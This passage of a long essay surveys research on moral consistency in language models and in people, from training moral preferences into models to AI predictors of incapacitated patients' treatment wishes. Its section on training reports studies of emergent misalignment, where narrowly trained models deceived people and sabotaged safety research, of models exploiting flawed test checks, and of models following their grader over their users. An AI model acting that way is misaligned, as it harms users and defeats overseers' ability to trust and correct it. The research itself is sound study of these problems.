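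According to both of Llama's answers to these two prompts, the lie can be a compassionate act. In one answer, the verdict depends on motives and consequences, and in the other, on weighing honesty against harm and long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict, but most readers would call it a difference of emphasis.

The library prompts supply different facts. In one, funding small rural branches would do more good than adding to city services. In the other, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should judge these cases differently. Llama's answers may still be inconsistent, since equal access is an obligation in one and optional in the other, but this test does not isolate the effect of rewording.

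The two studies are compatible because they used different models and compared different things, and the same kind of reason can support opposite verdicts. In the Heinz dilemma, which Kasat and colleagues included, a man considers stealing a drug that could save his wife. One answer might be that he should, because a human life always matters more than property. Another might be that he should not, because everyone's rights deserve equal respect. Both answers appeal to universal principles, so they could be scored at the same stage of moral reasoning.

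Kasat and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model with identical outputs for different problems is not reasoning about them, because the models' answers were nearly identical only in their stage. A person who thought carefully about universal principles would also score near the top in all six dilemmas. Better evidence for their doubts comes from models whose choices did not fit their stated reasons. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest mismatches, giving high-stage reasons for choices more typical of a lower stage. For most models, reasons and choices broadly agreed.

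### When judgment and decision come apart

A model's judgment of a person may also fail to predict how it would treat them. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories in which two patients need the same kidney. One of them has damaged their own health, for example by drinking heavily. On a five-point scale, the models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. But most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose at random.

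The models' answers are consistent with each other, however. The models also said that allocating the kidney on the basis of the patient's behaviour would be unfair, and someone can believe that a drinker is responsible for drinking without thinking that they should be denied a transplant for it. Models and people differ in how they connect responsibility with treatment. This difference grew when the models were allowed to reason for longer. Most became more willing to hold the patient responsible, but no more willing to let this decide who got the kidney.

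Small changes of wording affected the models' judgments here too. The models were less willing than people to say that a patient was "at fault" for being denied a kidney, even when they had rated "responsibility" in the same story. People's answers did not depend on the word in this way. A researcher who used the two words interchangeably would get different estimates of how much a model blames the patient.

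*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six language models on a dilemma in which someone witnesses a crime, and found that the models' moral judgments and stated decisions largely agreed. The study varied the seriousness of the crime and the culprit's relationship to the witness, from stranger to family member. It asked each model whether reporting is right, whether people report, and whether the model itself would. All six models said in the great majority of cases that reporting was right, but they expected people to report much less often, especially when the culprit was a friend or relative. The models' own stated decisions were closer to their judgments of what was right than to their predictions of what people would do.

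OpenAI's o3-mini judged it right to report a best friend for burglary, but predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so. The model can evidently describe how a close relationship affects people's choices without giving it much weight in its own verdict. If a user asks what people usually do and then what they ought to do, the model may give opposite answers without contradicting itself.

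The "decisions" in both studies are answers to hypothetical questions. The answers did not affect any patient's access to a kidney, and no model could report anyone. People's answers to such questions do not reliably predict their real choices, and agreement between a model's two answers about reporting a crime does not show that it would act on either. To test whether it would, researchers would have to give the model a way to send the report and a reason to believe that someone would read it.

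## Does a moral preference trained into a language model spread to new situations?

If children who are honest at school also tend to be honest at home, we still can't tell whether making a child more honest at school would make them more honest at home. To find out, researchers would have to change a person's moral preferences in one set of cases without changing anything else in that person's life. They can do this with a language model by training one of two identical copies on a particular kind of case, then comparing both copies on cases left out of the training. Apart from chance, any difference between the copies comes from the training.

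The comparison shows whether a preference has spread but not why, because training and test cases may share a tone, a question format or a grader as well as a moral feature.

### From one game to another

Early experiments used simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Researchers can train a model on these games with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score, called a reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A utilitarian reward could be the sum of both players' payoffs, while a deontological one could penalise defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

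Tennant and colleagues (2024) trained models with utilitarian and deontological rewards, and the models' behaviour carried over to similar games. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, doubt that this is strong evidence, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. A model that had only learned to pick the friendlier-sounding move would also have passed these tests.

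*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o to imitate either a selfish player or a morally motivated one, using worked examples instead of rewards. The examples all came from a single game, a prisoner's dilemma, and showed the best moves calculated for that type of player.

A moral preference trained in games can also spread too far. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites evidence that ethical constraints make models cooperate more but may also make them easier for selfish opponents to exploit. A model trained to return cooperation would be misapplying that principle if it cooperated with everyone.

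### Training on principles

An and Du used stories instead of games. They had Claude Sonnet 4 choose between two actions in each of 680 ambiguous dilemmas as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist. The dilemmas came from MoralChoice, the collection that Sauter and Schirmer also used. An and Du then trained Qwen-3-4B, a small open model, with rewards for reaching one framework's decisions and for reasoning in its terms. They tested the model on MoralChoice dilemmas it had not seen, using prompts that did not mention the framework.

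The model's "alignment score" rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and by 0.450 for deontology. These figures are not shares of decisions. If *s*ᶠ is the share of test decisions that fit framework *f*, the score is

exp(*s*ᶠ/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ᵍ/τ)

where the sum runs over all three frameworks *g*. The smaller τ is, the more the formula magnifies small differences. With τ = 1 the score could never rise by more than 0.42, so τ must have been smaller, and a gain of 0.757 could come from a much smaller change in the decisions.

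The frameworks also agree on most of the dilemmas. In the test set, the utilitarian choices correlated at 0.66 with those of another framework, which means the two recommend the same action about 82% of the time. Only the other 18% of dilemmas can show which of the two the model has learned.

### Good conduct learned from health questions

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI ran a much larger test in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated conversations that call for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. In one, a user preparing a blog post about turmeric can't find a study that the model cited earlier, and the model should retract the claim. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model received only ordinary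 training, in the same total amount.

The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of deception, safety, health advice and similar matters. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

A second experiment is more informative, because its 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. One of these tests used impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the checks. The score for avoiding such exploits rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Honest medical advice and honest programming share little vocabulary, so the model must have learned something more abstract than how to talk about medicine.

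Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained on the same conversations from all the domains but rewarded answers for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant gain on any of ten tests, while the original reward improved results on seven. Training on morally difficult conversations was therefore not enough without a reward for handling them well.

These gains are possible even though scores on different alignment tests are weakly correlated. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation was 0.107, lower than the 0.20 Hartshorne and May found for children's honesty. Correlations depend on differences between models, so a tendency that all the models share to about the same degree would hardly show up in them, and training could still strengthen it.

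Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own data. GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains left out of training and on general alignment tests. Two other models showed much weaker effects. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

### Broad misconduct after narrow training

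Researchers found unwanted spread first. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow bad behaviour, writing insecure code, also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In later studies, models gave harmful advice, deceived people and sabotaged safety research after narrow training.

Jagadeesh and colleagues reproduced the effect by training two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. One had not yet had any reinforcement learning, and the other had already had the beneficial-trait training. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

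| Test | No reinforcement learning | After beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Health advice for professionals | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's published rules for its models | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The second model learned to give bad health advice almost as thoroughly as the first, but the damage spread much less to other subjects. A model can therefore learn a behaviour well without the behaviour spreading far. Beneficial-trait training may not be what limited the spread, however. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long course of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, since the first model received none.

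The misconduct also varies across test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The changes that training made to this activity overlapped to a moderate or high degree between training prompts and test prompts, as we would expect if one internal shift affected both. No learning schedule they tried produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

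### Rewarding a model for its own moral arguments

A model might judge better if training rewarded good moral arguments instead of particular verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, using a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical frameworks, such as Kantian deontology and care ethics. It wrote eight answers for each combination of dilemma and framework, then compared every pair in both orders to judge which argument was better. Answers that won more comparisons earned a higher reward.

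The researchers then tested the model on three existing collections: MoralChoice, a set of everyday advice posts, and a set of fables. They also tried a method that takes less compute, showing the untrained model four worked examples.

| What the test measured | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
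| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Takes the narrator's side, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not tested |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options. It did not noticeably reduce the model's tendency to side with whoever was telling the story, and it made the model's answers about fables slightly worse.

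Even the consistency was limited to the kind of task that the training rewarded. When the trained model judged which of two human-written arguments was better, its preference depended on their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The change that spread most clearly was in writing style. Words like "must" and "should" became much more frequent, and words like "because" and "though" became rarer. These changes were mostly the same under all five frameworks, and Kantian vocabulary became *less* common in the Kantian answers. The reward favoured "must" and "should" more strongly than any other feature of style the researchers tracked.

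Two variations on the training gave similar gains in consistency. One used invented dilemmas, and the other used rewards that also shaped the model's hidden reasoning. In both, the model sided with the narrator about 4 points more often than in the main version. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version only once, so this gap may partly be chance, but in all three runs the model became more consistent and its judgment did not improve.

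### How a trait can spread without a reward

The training rewarded argument but did not explicitly reward more "musts". *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average value changes under natural selection.

Let *s* be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, so that the average of *s* is the trait's frequency, *T*. Let ω be the probability of an answer after a training update divided by its probability before. The new frequency is the average of ω*s* over the old answers. The average of ω is 1, because probabilities always add up to 1, so the change in frequency is

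Δ*T* = E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] = E[ω*s*] − E[ω]E[*s*] = Cov(ω, *s*)

where E stands for the average. The trait becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to be the ones that training makes more likely, whatever the reason. In this invented example, a model answers arithmetic questions after a user has suggested an answer, and the reward depends only on being right.

| Answer | Share before | ω | Share after |
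|---|---|---|---|
| Right, matches the suggestion | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Right, differs from the suggestion | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Wrong, matches the suggestion | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong, differs from the suggestion | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

The reward for a right answer is the same whether or not the answer agrees with the user. Agreement still rises from 40% to 44% because the user is often right. If the user's suggestions were usually wrong, the same reward would make agreement less common.

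Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment with a very small model and varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90%. They then measured how far wrong suggestions swayed the model on 512 fixed test questions. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change. This match is not very surprising, because the equation is true by definition and ω comes from the model *after* each update. The equation can therefore describe how a trait spread, but not forecast whether it will.

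*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt at a forecast. If a behaviour appears in a share π of a model's answers, and those answers have an average advantage *Ā* in reward, then each batch of training adds

Δθ = κη · π · *Ā*

to the behaviour's weight, where κη is a constant of the training method. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 10% of answers gains ten times as much per batch as one found in 1%. The developers report that a behaviour's starting frequency and its advantage together predicted its later course better than the starting frequency alone.

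Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to measure separately the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on more than one reinforcement-learning set-up.

Varied training could favour strategies that work across many tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose training has 600 updates. A trick that works on only one task gains 0.02 in log-odds from each update on that task, while a strategy that works on every task gains 0.01 from every update. With a single task, the trick gains 12 in total and the general strategy gains 6. With ten tasks of 60 updates each, each task's trick gains only 1.2, and the general strategy still gains 6. If, in the ten-task case, each of them began in 1% of answers and they did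 not compete, each trick would end at about 3% and the general strategy at about 80%.

Training a model on varied moral situations may make it more likely to learn a strategy that spreads to new ones, but that strategy could be pleasing the grader rather than a moral preference such as honesty.

Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, show that spread also depends on which biases the learner can adopt. In their economic model, a trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the learner adopts a new bias that is a compromise between fitting the training and keeping the old bias. Suppose the learner has a bias of 10 in every situation, the trainer wants 0, and training can reach a fifth of situations. If errors are squared and the learner weighs the old and new biases equally, prescribing the action *a* gives a new bias of 0.2*a* + 8. Prescribing the correct action, 0, leaves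 a bias of 8 in the untrained situations. Prescribing −5, an over-correction, lowers that bias to 7 and reduces the average squared error over all situations from 51.2 to 44.2. If the bias could differ freely between situations, the learner could obey in training and keep the old bias everywhere else.

### What do the training and test cases share?

Four explanations of spread make different predictions.

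| What the training strengthened | Where behaviour should change | A test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| A moral feature, such as concern for truth | Wherever truth is at stake | Keep the feature and change the subject |
| A persona, or simulated character | In everything typical of that character | Test conduct unrelated to the trained feature |
| A form of answer | Wherever the form fits, whether or not the answer is right | Ask questions whose right answers need a different form |
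| Pursuit of reward | Wherever the model has beliefs about what its grader favours | Make the grader's preferences conflict with the user's |

The health experiment is evidence against form being the whole explanation, because the programming tests called for very different answers. Form does explain most of the result in the experiment with moral arguments, where the style carried over but the quality of the judgments did not.

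A moral feature is harder to separate from a persona. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* sets out the persona explanation, in which a model uses high-level internal features to simulate a character between reading the prompt and choosing each word, and training may reinforce those features along with the answer. This explanation fits emergent misalignment well, since insecure code and harmful advice have little in common except the sort of character who would supply both. The overlapping internal shifts that Zhang and colleagues found are compatible with a persona, but a general change of tone could also produce them. The health experiment can't distinguish a moral feature from a persona because its 15 traits covered so much of good conduct that few moral tests fell outside them. Training on truthfulness alone and then testing generosity would be more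 informative.

A toy experiment suggests that groups of answers can shift together even when the questions stay the same. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times, letting it choose its own rewards. Every run used the same questions in the same order, but half of the runs worded the request for a reward differently from the other half. The resulting models varied widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Most were fairly internally consistent, but many had come to answer "yes" to any question rather than adopt a persona.

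*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether a model pursues reward. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and that some other authority, such as its users, favoured another. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect, so reinforcement learning does not always produce it. The method could show whether a model with beneficial-trait training would stay truthful after learning that its grader preferred flattery.

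Features that always occur together in training are a problem for all of these tests. If the honest answer is also the cautious one in every training case, a model may learn caution instead of honesty, and a test can reveal this only if it includes cases where honesty requires a blunt answer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents with more than 100 different training histories in over 250 new environments and found that salient features drove how the agents' goals generalised.

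## How far can a person's values be inferred beyond the cases that person has judged?

Researchers can test a trained language model on as many new cases as they like, but a person may be unconscious, unavailable or undecided. Someone else then has to work out their answer from what they have said and done before. If the person has no recorded choices in cases of that kind, the inference is an extrapolation. Relatives and doctors often have to extrapolate when patients can no longer decide about their own treatment.

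### Three possible targets

Suppose Viktor has always said that he would refuse a ventilator, because he thinks that people who go on one never come off it. He now has pneumonia and is too confused to decide, but would probably recover after a week on a ventilator. We could try to infer three things:

- what Viktor would choose now if he could answer
- what he would endorse after reflection, with accurate information and time to think
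- what would be right for him

A patient who has always refused treatment would probably refuse it again. If he learned that most patients like him recover, he might accept. Even if he would still refuse after careful thought, his doctor might believe that treatment would be better for him.

In medical ethics, the standard of substituted judgment says that relatives should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The best-interests standard aims at the patient's overall well-being, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains. Developers planning a tool for resuscitation decisions write on a BMJ blog that they quickly ran into the problem of choosing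 what it should predict. They could train it to predict the instruction in a patient's file, the one the patient would have wanted, or the one that patient and doctor would have agreed on.

Evidence about consistency directly supports only predictions about what a person would choose now. If Viktor has refused ventilators ten times, he will probably refuse again. To learn what he would endorse after reflection, we would have to correct any mistake behind his refusals and see whether he changed his mind. A record of his choices cannot establish what is right for him without a further moral premise, such as that people's own choices should settle the matter.

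### Predicting what a patient would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

Relatives are often wrong about what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 studies in which patients answered hypothetical questions about treatment and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. That is better than a coin toss, but a coin toss is too easy a standard because a stranger could also beat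 it by guessing the most common answer. In one American survey, 75% of people said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery, so a stranger who predicted that answer for everyone surveyed would be right 75% of the time.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the rule could be compared with relatives' predictions, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and relatives in 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave relatives no overall advantage. The rule and the relatives may have been right about different patients, though, in which case combining their predictions could work better than using either alone.

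Talking about treatment in advance did not make relatives better at predicting patients' wishes in the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes two small studies in which relatives who had discussed the patient's wishes, or listened to the patient discuss them, predicted those wishes more accurately.

Earp and colleagues propose a "personalized patient preference predictor" (P4), a language model further trained on material from one person, such as emails, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. It would predict which treatment the person would want, how sure they would be, and whom they would want to decide. A woman might want tube feeding even if most women her age would not, and a P4 might detect this where a rule based on averages could not. It could also help patients who have no relatives to speak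 for them.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), from the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine, describes a related system built with other machine-learning methods. Its three models predict whether Swiss adults would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. This supports the use of prediction in general, but the case for a *personalized* predictor depends on how much more accurate the third model is than the demographic one. Kim and colleagues similarly had to compare individual with shared weights to show that people's own choices carried over.

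### Is a personal predictor unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's writings express a view on the treatment, relatives and doctors should read those writings directly. If the writings express no such view, Marchegiani argues, the P4's answer will be based on patterns from other people, even though it sounds like the patient's own view. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find the patient's relevant statements and display them word for word, with their dates and contexts, so that relatives can tell a serious remark from a joke.

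The dilemma overlooks evidence that can help predict a choice without stating it. The first eight Moral Machine choices improved the prediction of the ninth, although none of them contained the answer. Marchegiani could reply that relatives can draw such inferences from the retrieved statements, but people proposed predictors because relatives have a poor record of making them. Retrieval is still easier to check than prediction, and a hospital could use both.

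In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (2024), Starke and Jox object that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if we don't know why. Their reply is convincing if we only want to know what he would choose now. But if he refuses because of a factual mistake, as Viktor does, we need to know his reasons to judge whether he would still refuse after learning the truth.

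Nobody can fully check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would choose. As Earp and colleagues point out, the patient may die, or may recover but answer differently because of the illness. Researchers can test predictors on people who can still answer, ideally shortly before they lose capacity. But healthy people imagining a serious illness may choose differently from people who have one, so high accuracy on hypothetical questions is not enough to validate a predictor.

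*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple AI proxy with 15 people aged 40 and over. Each person decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The proxy used their earlier answers to recommend a decision, which they saw only after making their own choice. They agreed with the proxy 86.7% of the time. However, according to Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, in about 12% of cases participants first disagreed with the proxy and then changed their minds. If the 86.7% includes these cases, the proxy matched people's first choices only about 75% of the time, and the rest of the agreement came from persuasion.

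### Simulating named people

Language models can also simulate a particular person's answers to many kinds of questions. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 people and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* summarises the results as normalized accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. On a long-running American opinion survey, the score was 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.86 with survey answers added. A model given only each person's demographic details scored 0.74, so most of the accuracy came from what demographically similar people have in common. On economic games, which are closer to moral choices than most survey questions, the simulations scored only 0.66.

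For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia and colleagues collected answers to more than 500 questions from over 2,000 Americans, gave a language model most of each person's answers, and had it predict the rest. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the predictions were right 71.7% of the time, about 88% as often as people gave the same answers when asked again. The simulations reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that the researchers tested.

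A model can predict a person's choices more accurately when it is given less information about them. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins (2026)* replaced the full survey record with a summary of the answers relevant to the task, which was predicting purchases at different prices. Accuracy rose from 57% to 62% in one round of the survey and from 56% to 63% in another. The model apparently had trouble picking out the relevant answers from the hundreds in a person's full record.

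These tests mainly concern opinions, personality and consumer choices, but *Who Gets the Kidney? (2025)* tested moral choices. A small neural network fitted to 20 of a person's choices between kidney patients predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy, or 76% when people could also express indecision. Language models given the same 20 choices in their prompts improved little or not at all, even though the network's results show that the choices contained useful information about the person.

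A simulation may be accurate only because it gives the answer most people give, so *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* also measures the correlation between the simulations' answers and those of the people they represent.

Simulations of public figures are harder still to check. Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, built virtual versions of 181 chief executives from their speeches, interviews and annual reports. In a preliminary test with 25 of them, the researchers gave some versions numerical scores for moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty. Those versions answered a moral questionnaire roughly in line with their scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 for four of the five concerns. Versions given only the executives' own words showed little agreement with the scores. These results suggest that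 a language model can follow a moral profile, but they don't show that the profile is accurate. The researchers compared the final simulations with a separate group of people, not with the executives' own answers.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would then act on the wishes that people would share.

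The proposal is appealing partly because people can mistakenly choose something they don't want. In one of his examples, someone chooses box A because they think it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving them box A would follow their choice but frustrate their wish. The proposal also avoids making present moral mistakes permanent. An AI that faithfully carried out the choices of a slave-owning society would preserve slavery, while one that considered what its members would want with better information and more thought might not.

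One objection is that reflection may not lead everyone to the same conclusions. Moral philosophers have thought about these questions for years, yet some are utilitarians and others firmly reject utilitarianism. Even one person might reach different conclusions depending on which cases they considered first. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, 15 seconds of reflection did not protect philosophers from order effects, though much longer and better-informed reflection might.

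Yudkowsky anticipated disagreement and wanted the AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. This makes the proposal safer but may leave the AI with little to do on the questions that divide people most. We also can't check the extrapolation by asking the better-informed people it describes, because they don't exist. Even if everyone would agree after reflection, we would need a separate argument that they were right. Defenders can reply that we have no better standard, since anyone who rejects the result must rely on their own reflection.

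### From kidneys to ventilators to future people

An invented example makes the assumptions behind an inference easier to see. Hanna has made 60 choices between kidney patients, described by the eight features that Keswani and colleagues used. A model fitted to her choices adds 0.1 to a patient's score for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent child and 0.2 for each year on the waiting list. We can ignore the other five features because they are the same for both patients.

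Suppose we want to predict Hanna's choice between two new patients. The first would gain 20 years, has no children and has waited 2 years, which gives a score of 2.4. The second would gain 10 years, has two children and has waited 5 years, which gives 3.0. The model predicts a 65% chance that she will choose the second. This pair is described by the same features as the earlier ones, so we only have to assume that her weights have stayed the same and can still be added together. The 82% accuracy in *Who Gets the Kidney?* is good evidence for this in most people, but weaker evidence for someone whose answers and weights keep changing.

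Suppose two patients with pneumonia need the last ventilator. One has no children and would gain 20 years, and the other has two children and would gain 10. They both score 2.0 on the features shared with the kidney cases, so the predicted chance that Hanna chooses the parent is 50%. But the parent arrived an hour earlier. Hanna may have favoured kidney patients who had waited longer because she believes in first come, first served, or because years of dialysis are hard. Her kidney choices fit both explanations. If dialysis was the reason, an hour's wait should make no difference. If she cares about the order of arrival and gives arriving first as much weight as five years on the kidney list, the parent's chance rises to 73%.

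We also have to assume that years of life and children count as much for ventilators as for kidneys. A patient who doesn't receive a kidney can often stay on dialysis, while one who doesn't receive a ventilator may die within hours. Hanna might therefore care less about life expectancy and more about giving each patient an equal chance. If doctors would have to take the ventilator from someone already using it, she might also object to causing a death, which none of the kidney choices involved. Helzer and colleagues found that people tend to keep their rank relative to others across different sacrificial dilemmas, so there is some reason to expect a person's choices about kidneys and ventilators to be related. But they did not test whether the same weights carry over, and neither did any of the studies of feature-weight models described earlier.

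Finally, suppose Hanna must choose between two programmes that cost the same. One would give 100 kidney patients ten more years of life each. The other would fund research that gives 1,000 people ten more years each a century from now. If we simply add up the years, the research scores ten times as high, and the model predicts with near certainty that she will choose it.

Her choices don't justify this certainty. Each kidney choice was between two patients, so Hanna never showed how much the number of people saved matters to her. All the patients were alive at the same time, so she never showed whether a life in the next century counts as much as one today. Some policies affect who is born, and she may not think creating a person who lives for 40 years is as good as giving an existing person 40 more years. The model's probability accounts for some inconsistency in close decisions, but not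 for the possibility that the model doesn't apply.

Asking Hanna to make more kidney choices would not show us how she values future people. Kahane and colleagues found that people who care about future generations score higher on impartial beneficence, so a questionnaire about impartiality would probably be more useful. Hanna may also have no settled view about future people. Her answer could then depend on how we asked the question, and it would be better to help her think about it than to predict her first answer.

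### Which of a person's changing views should count?

Seriously ill patients often change their minds about what they want at the end of life. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

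Some of these changes may be random. Suppose a patient has a fixed preference but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one change is 18% if researchers ask twice and 52% if they ask seven times. Studies that asked more often did find that more patients changed their answers. But changes were also related to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them.

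Someone's most recent answer, or preferably an average of several recent ones, is usually the best guide to what they would choose now, but not always to what they would endorse after reflection. In one study in the review, heart-failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. If such a patient asks for aggressive treatment because they expect a cure, we can predict that they will ask for it again, but we can also think that they would decide differently if they understood their condition.

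An earlier view can therefore deserve more weight than a later one if the person was better informed or less tired at the time. Choices alone don't always show whether this was so, as with the kidney participants who came to rely on fewer features. This is why Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons. When someone gives different answers to the same case, we can also show them the answers and ask which one they stand by.

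More reflection does not necessarily make a judgment more authentic. The people who changed their minds to agree with the AI proxy had considered more arguments than before, but the proxy chose those arguments. Their new view would be better evidence of what they value if they reached it after hearing the best arguments on both sides, in either order, and still held it a few weeks later.

A change in circumstances sometimes changes a person's values. A healthy woman might say that she would rather die than live with severe paralysis, then become paralysed and find her life worth living. Both views were sincere and may have been well informed when she held them. If she later loses the capacity to decide, Earp and colleagues' approach would favour her later view, because it aims to predict what patients wanted when they were last able to decide for themselves. That rule is reasonable, but choosing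 it is a moral decision about which of her judgments has authority, and consistency data cannot justify it.

### What each side would allow

A situationist such as Doris could accept the prediction about new kidney patients, because it assumes only a narrow disposition in familiar circumstances. He would want separate evidence before extending it to decisions about ventilators, and would probably reject the inference about future people. He might also doubt that Hanna's questionnaire answers predict what she would do in a hospital, facing a frightened family.

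A trait researcher would allow more general inferences, as long as they concern averages and comparisons between people. If Hanna gives more weight than others to life expectancy in kidney allocation, she may also do so on average across many other rationing decisions. Her decision in a single ventilator case is much harder to predict, even with a complete record of her past choices. To infer her judgments about future people, the researcher would look for a trait known to predict such judgments instead of relying on her kidney choices.

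A holist about reasons, like Dancy, would object mainly to carrying fixed weights over from one case to another. Having dependent children might count in a patient's favour when deciding who gets a kidney, but not in a hospital that has promised to treat everyone equally. The holist could still use Hanna's choices to predict what she would notice in the ventilator case, but predicting her verdict would require a full description of the case and some idea of how its features affect one another.

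All three can accept the prediction about new kidney patients, but kidney choices alone don't give any of them good grounds for a confident inference about future people. They disagree most about ventilators, where asking Hanna a few direct questions would help more than further argument.

### What to report, and when to ask

Anyone who infers a person's values should first say whether they are estimating what that person would choose, what that person would think after reflection, or what would be right. They should also separate evidence about that person from evidence about people in general. A family might reasonably treat "she told us this last year" differently from "most women of her age would want this", even if both lead to a 75% prediction.

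A single probability can hide the most important uncertainty. For Hanna and the ventilator, a useful report might read as follows:

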